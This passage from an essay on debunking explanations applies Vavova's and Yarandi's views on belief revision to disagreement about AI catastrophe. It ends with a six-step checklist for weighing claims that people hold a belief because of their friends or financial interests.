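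Vavova shows that the wrong rule easily leads to general doubt. If people had to give up any belief unless they had independent reason to think they were *not* mistaken, they would have to trust their eyes to check their memory, then trust something else to check their eyes, and eventually they would have nothing left to check with. White concluded from this problem that people must sometimes be allowed to trust their own reasoning without independent support. Vavova thinks that concedes too much. Under her rule, people must revise a belief only when they have a positive reason to think they have gone wrong, and most people have no such reason to doubt, for example, their date of birth.

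Her rule can't help someone who has to set aside all their beliefs at once, because they would have nothing left to judge with. But anyone can set aside their opinion about AI catastrophe and still know some history, understand statistics, and look up how well different people predicted the last few years of AI.

Reliabilism is less help with the main question, because no one knows how reliable people are when they argue in several steps about machines that don't exist yet. There have been too few chances to check. This is a reason for both concerned people and sceptics to be less confident, since the sceptics' optimism rests on almost as many steps.

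Vavova's rule may also be too easy on people who never look for reasons to doubt their beliefs. Someone who has only ever met people who agree with her may have no particular reason to think she is mistaken. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi calls a case gray when learning about a suspicious influence is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief. He argues that the person then has a practical reason to do something about the worry. The student from the safety club might spend a month with people from the start-up club, and a start-up club member might do the reverse.

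### How to judge "they believe it because…"

The following steps apply equally to "safety researchers are worried because their friends are" and "engineers aren't worried because they own shares in AI companies".

1. **Check the argument first, if you can.** If it contains a clear mistake, you don't need to know anyone's motives to reject it. If you can't find one, their motives won't supply it.
2. **Find out whether the cause was really at work.** Plenty of people have worried friends or AI shares. Ask whether similar people without them believe something different, and whether the belief came before or after the friends or the shares.
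3. **Ask whether the cause would have worked just as well if the belief were false.** A friend who passes on a sound paper is a social cause, but the paper is still evidence.
4. **Take away only what the cause discredits.** If people copied one another, count them as one person. Then go back to the estimate you would have had without the others, and no further.
5. **Put the same questions to the other side, to yourself, and to whoever offered the explanation.** Write down what would count as a bad answer before you start, so that you can't excuse in your own camp what you condemned in the other.
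6. **If you still can't tell, look for evidence that neither side's friends or finances could have produced.** A prediction that the two sides disagreed about in advance is better for this than another story about why people believe things.
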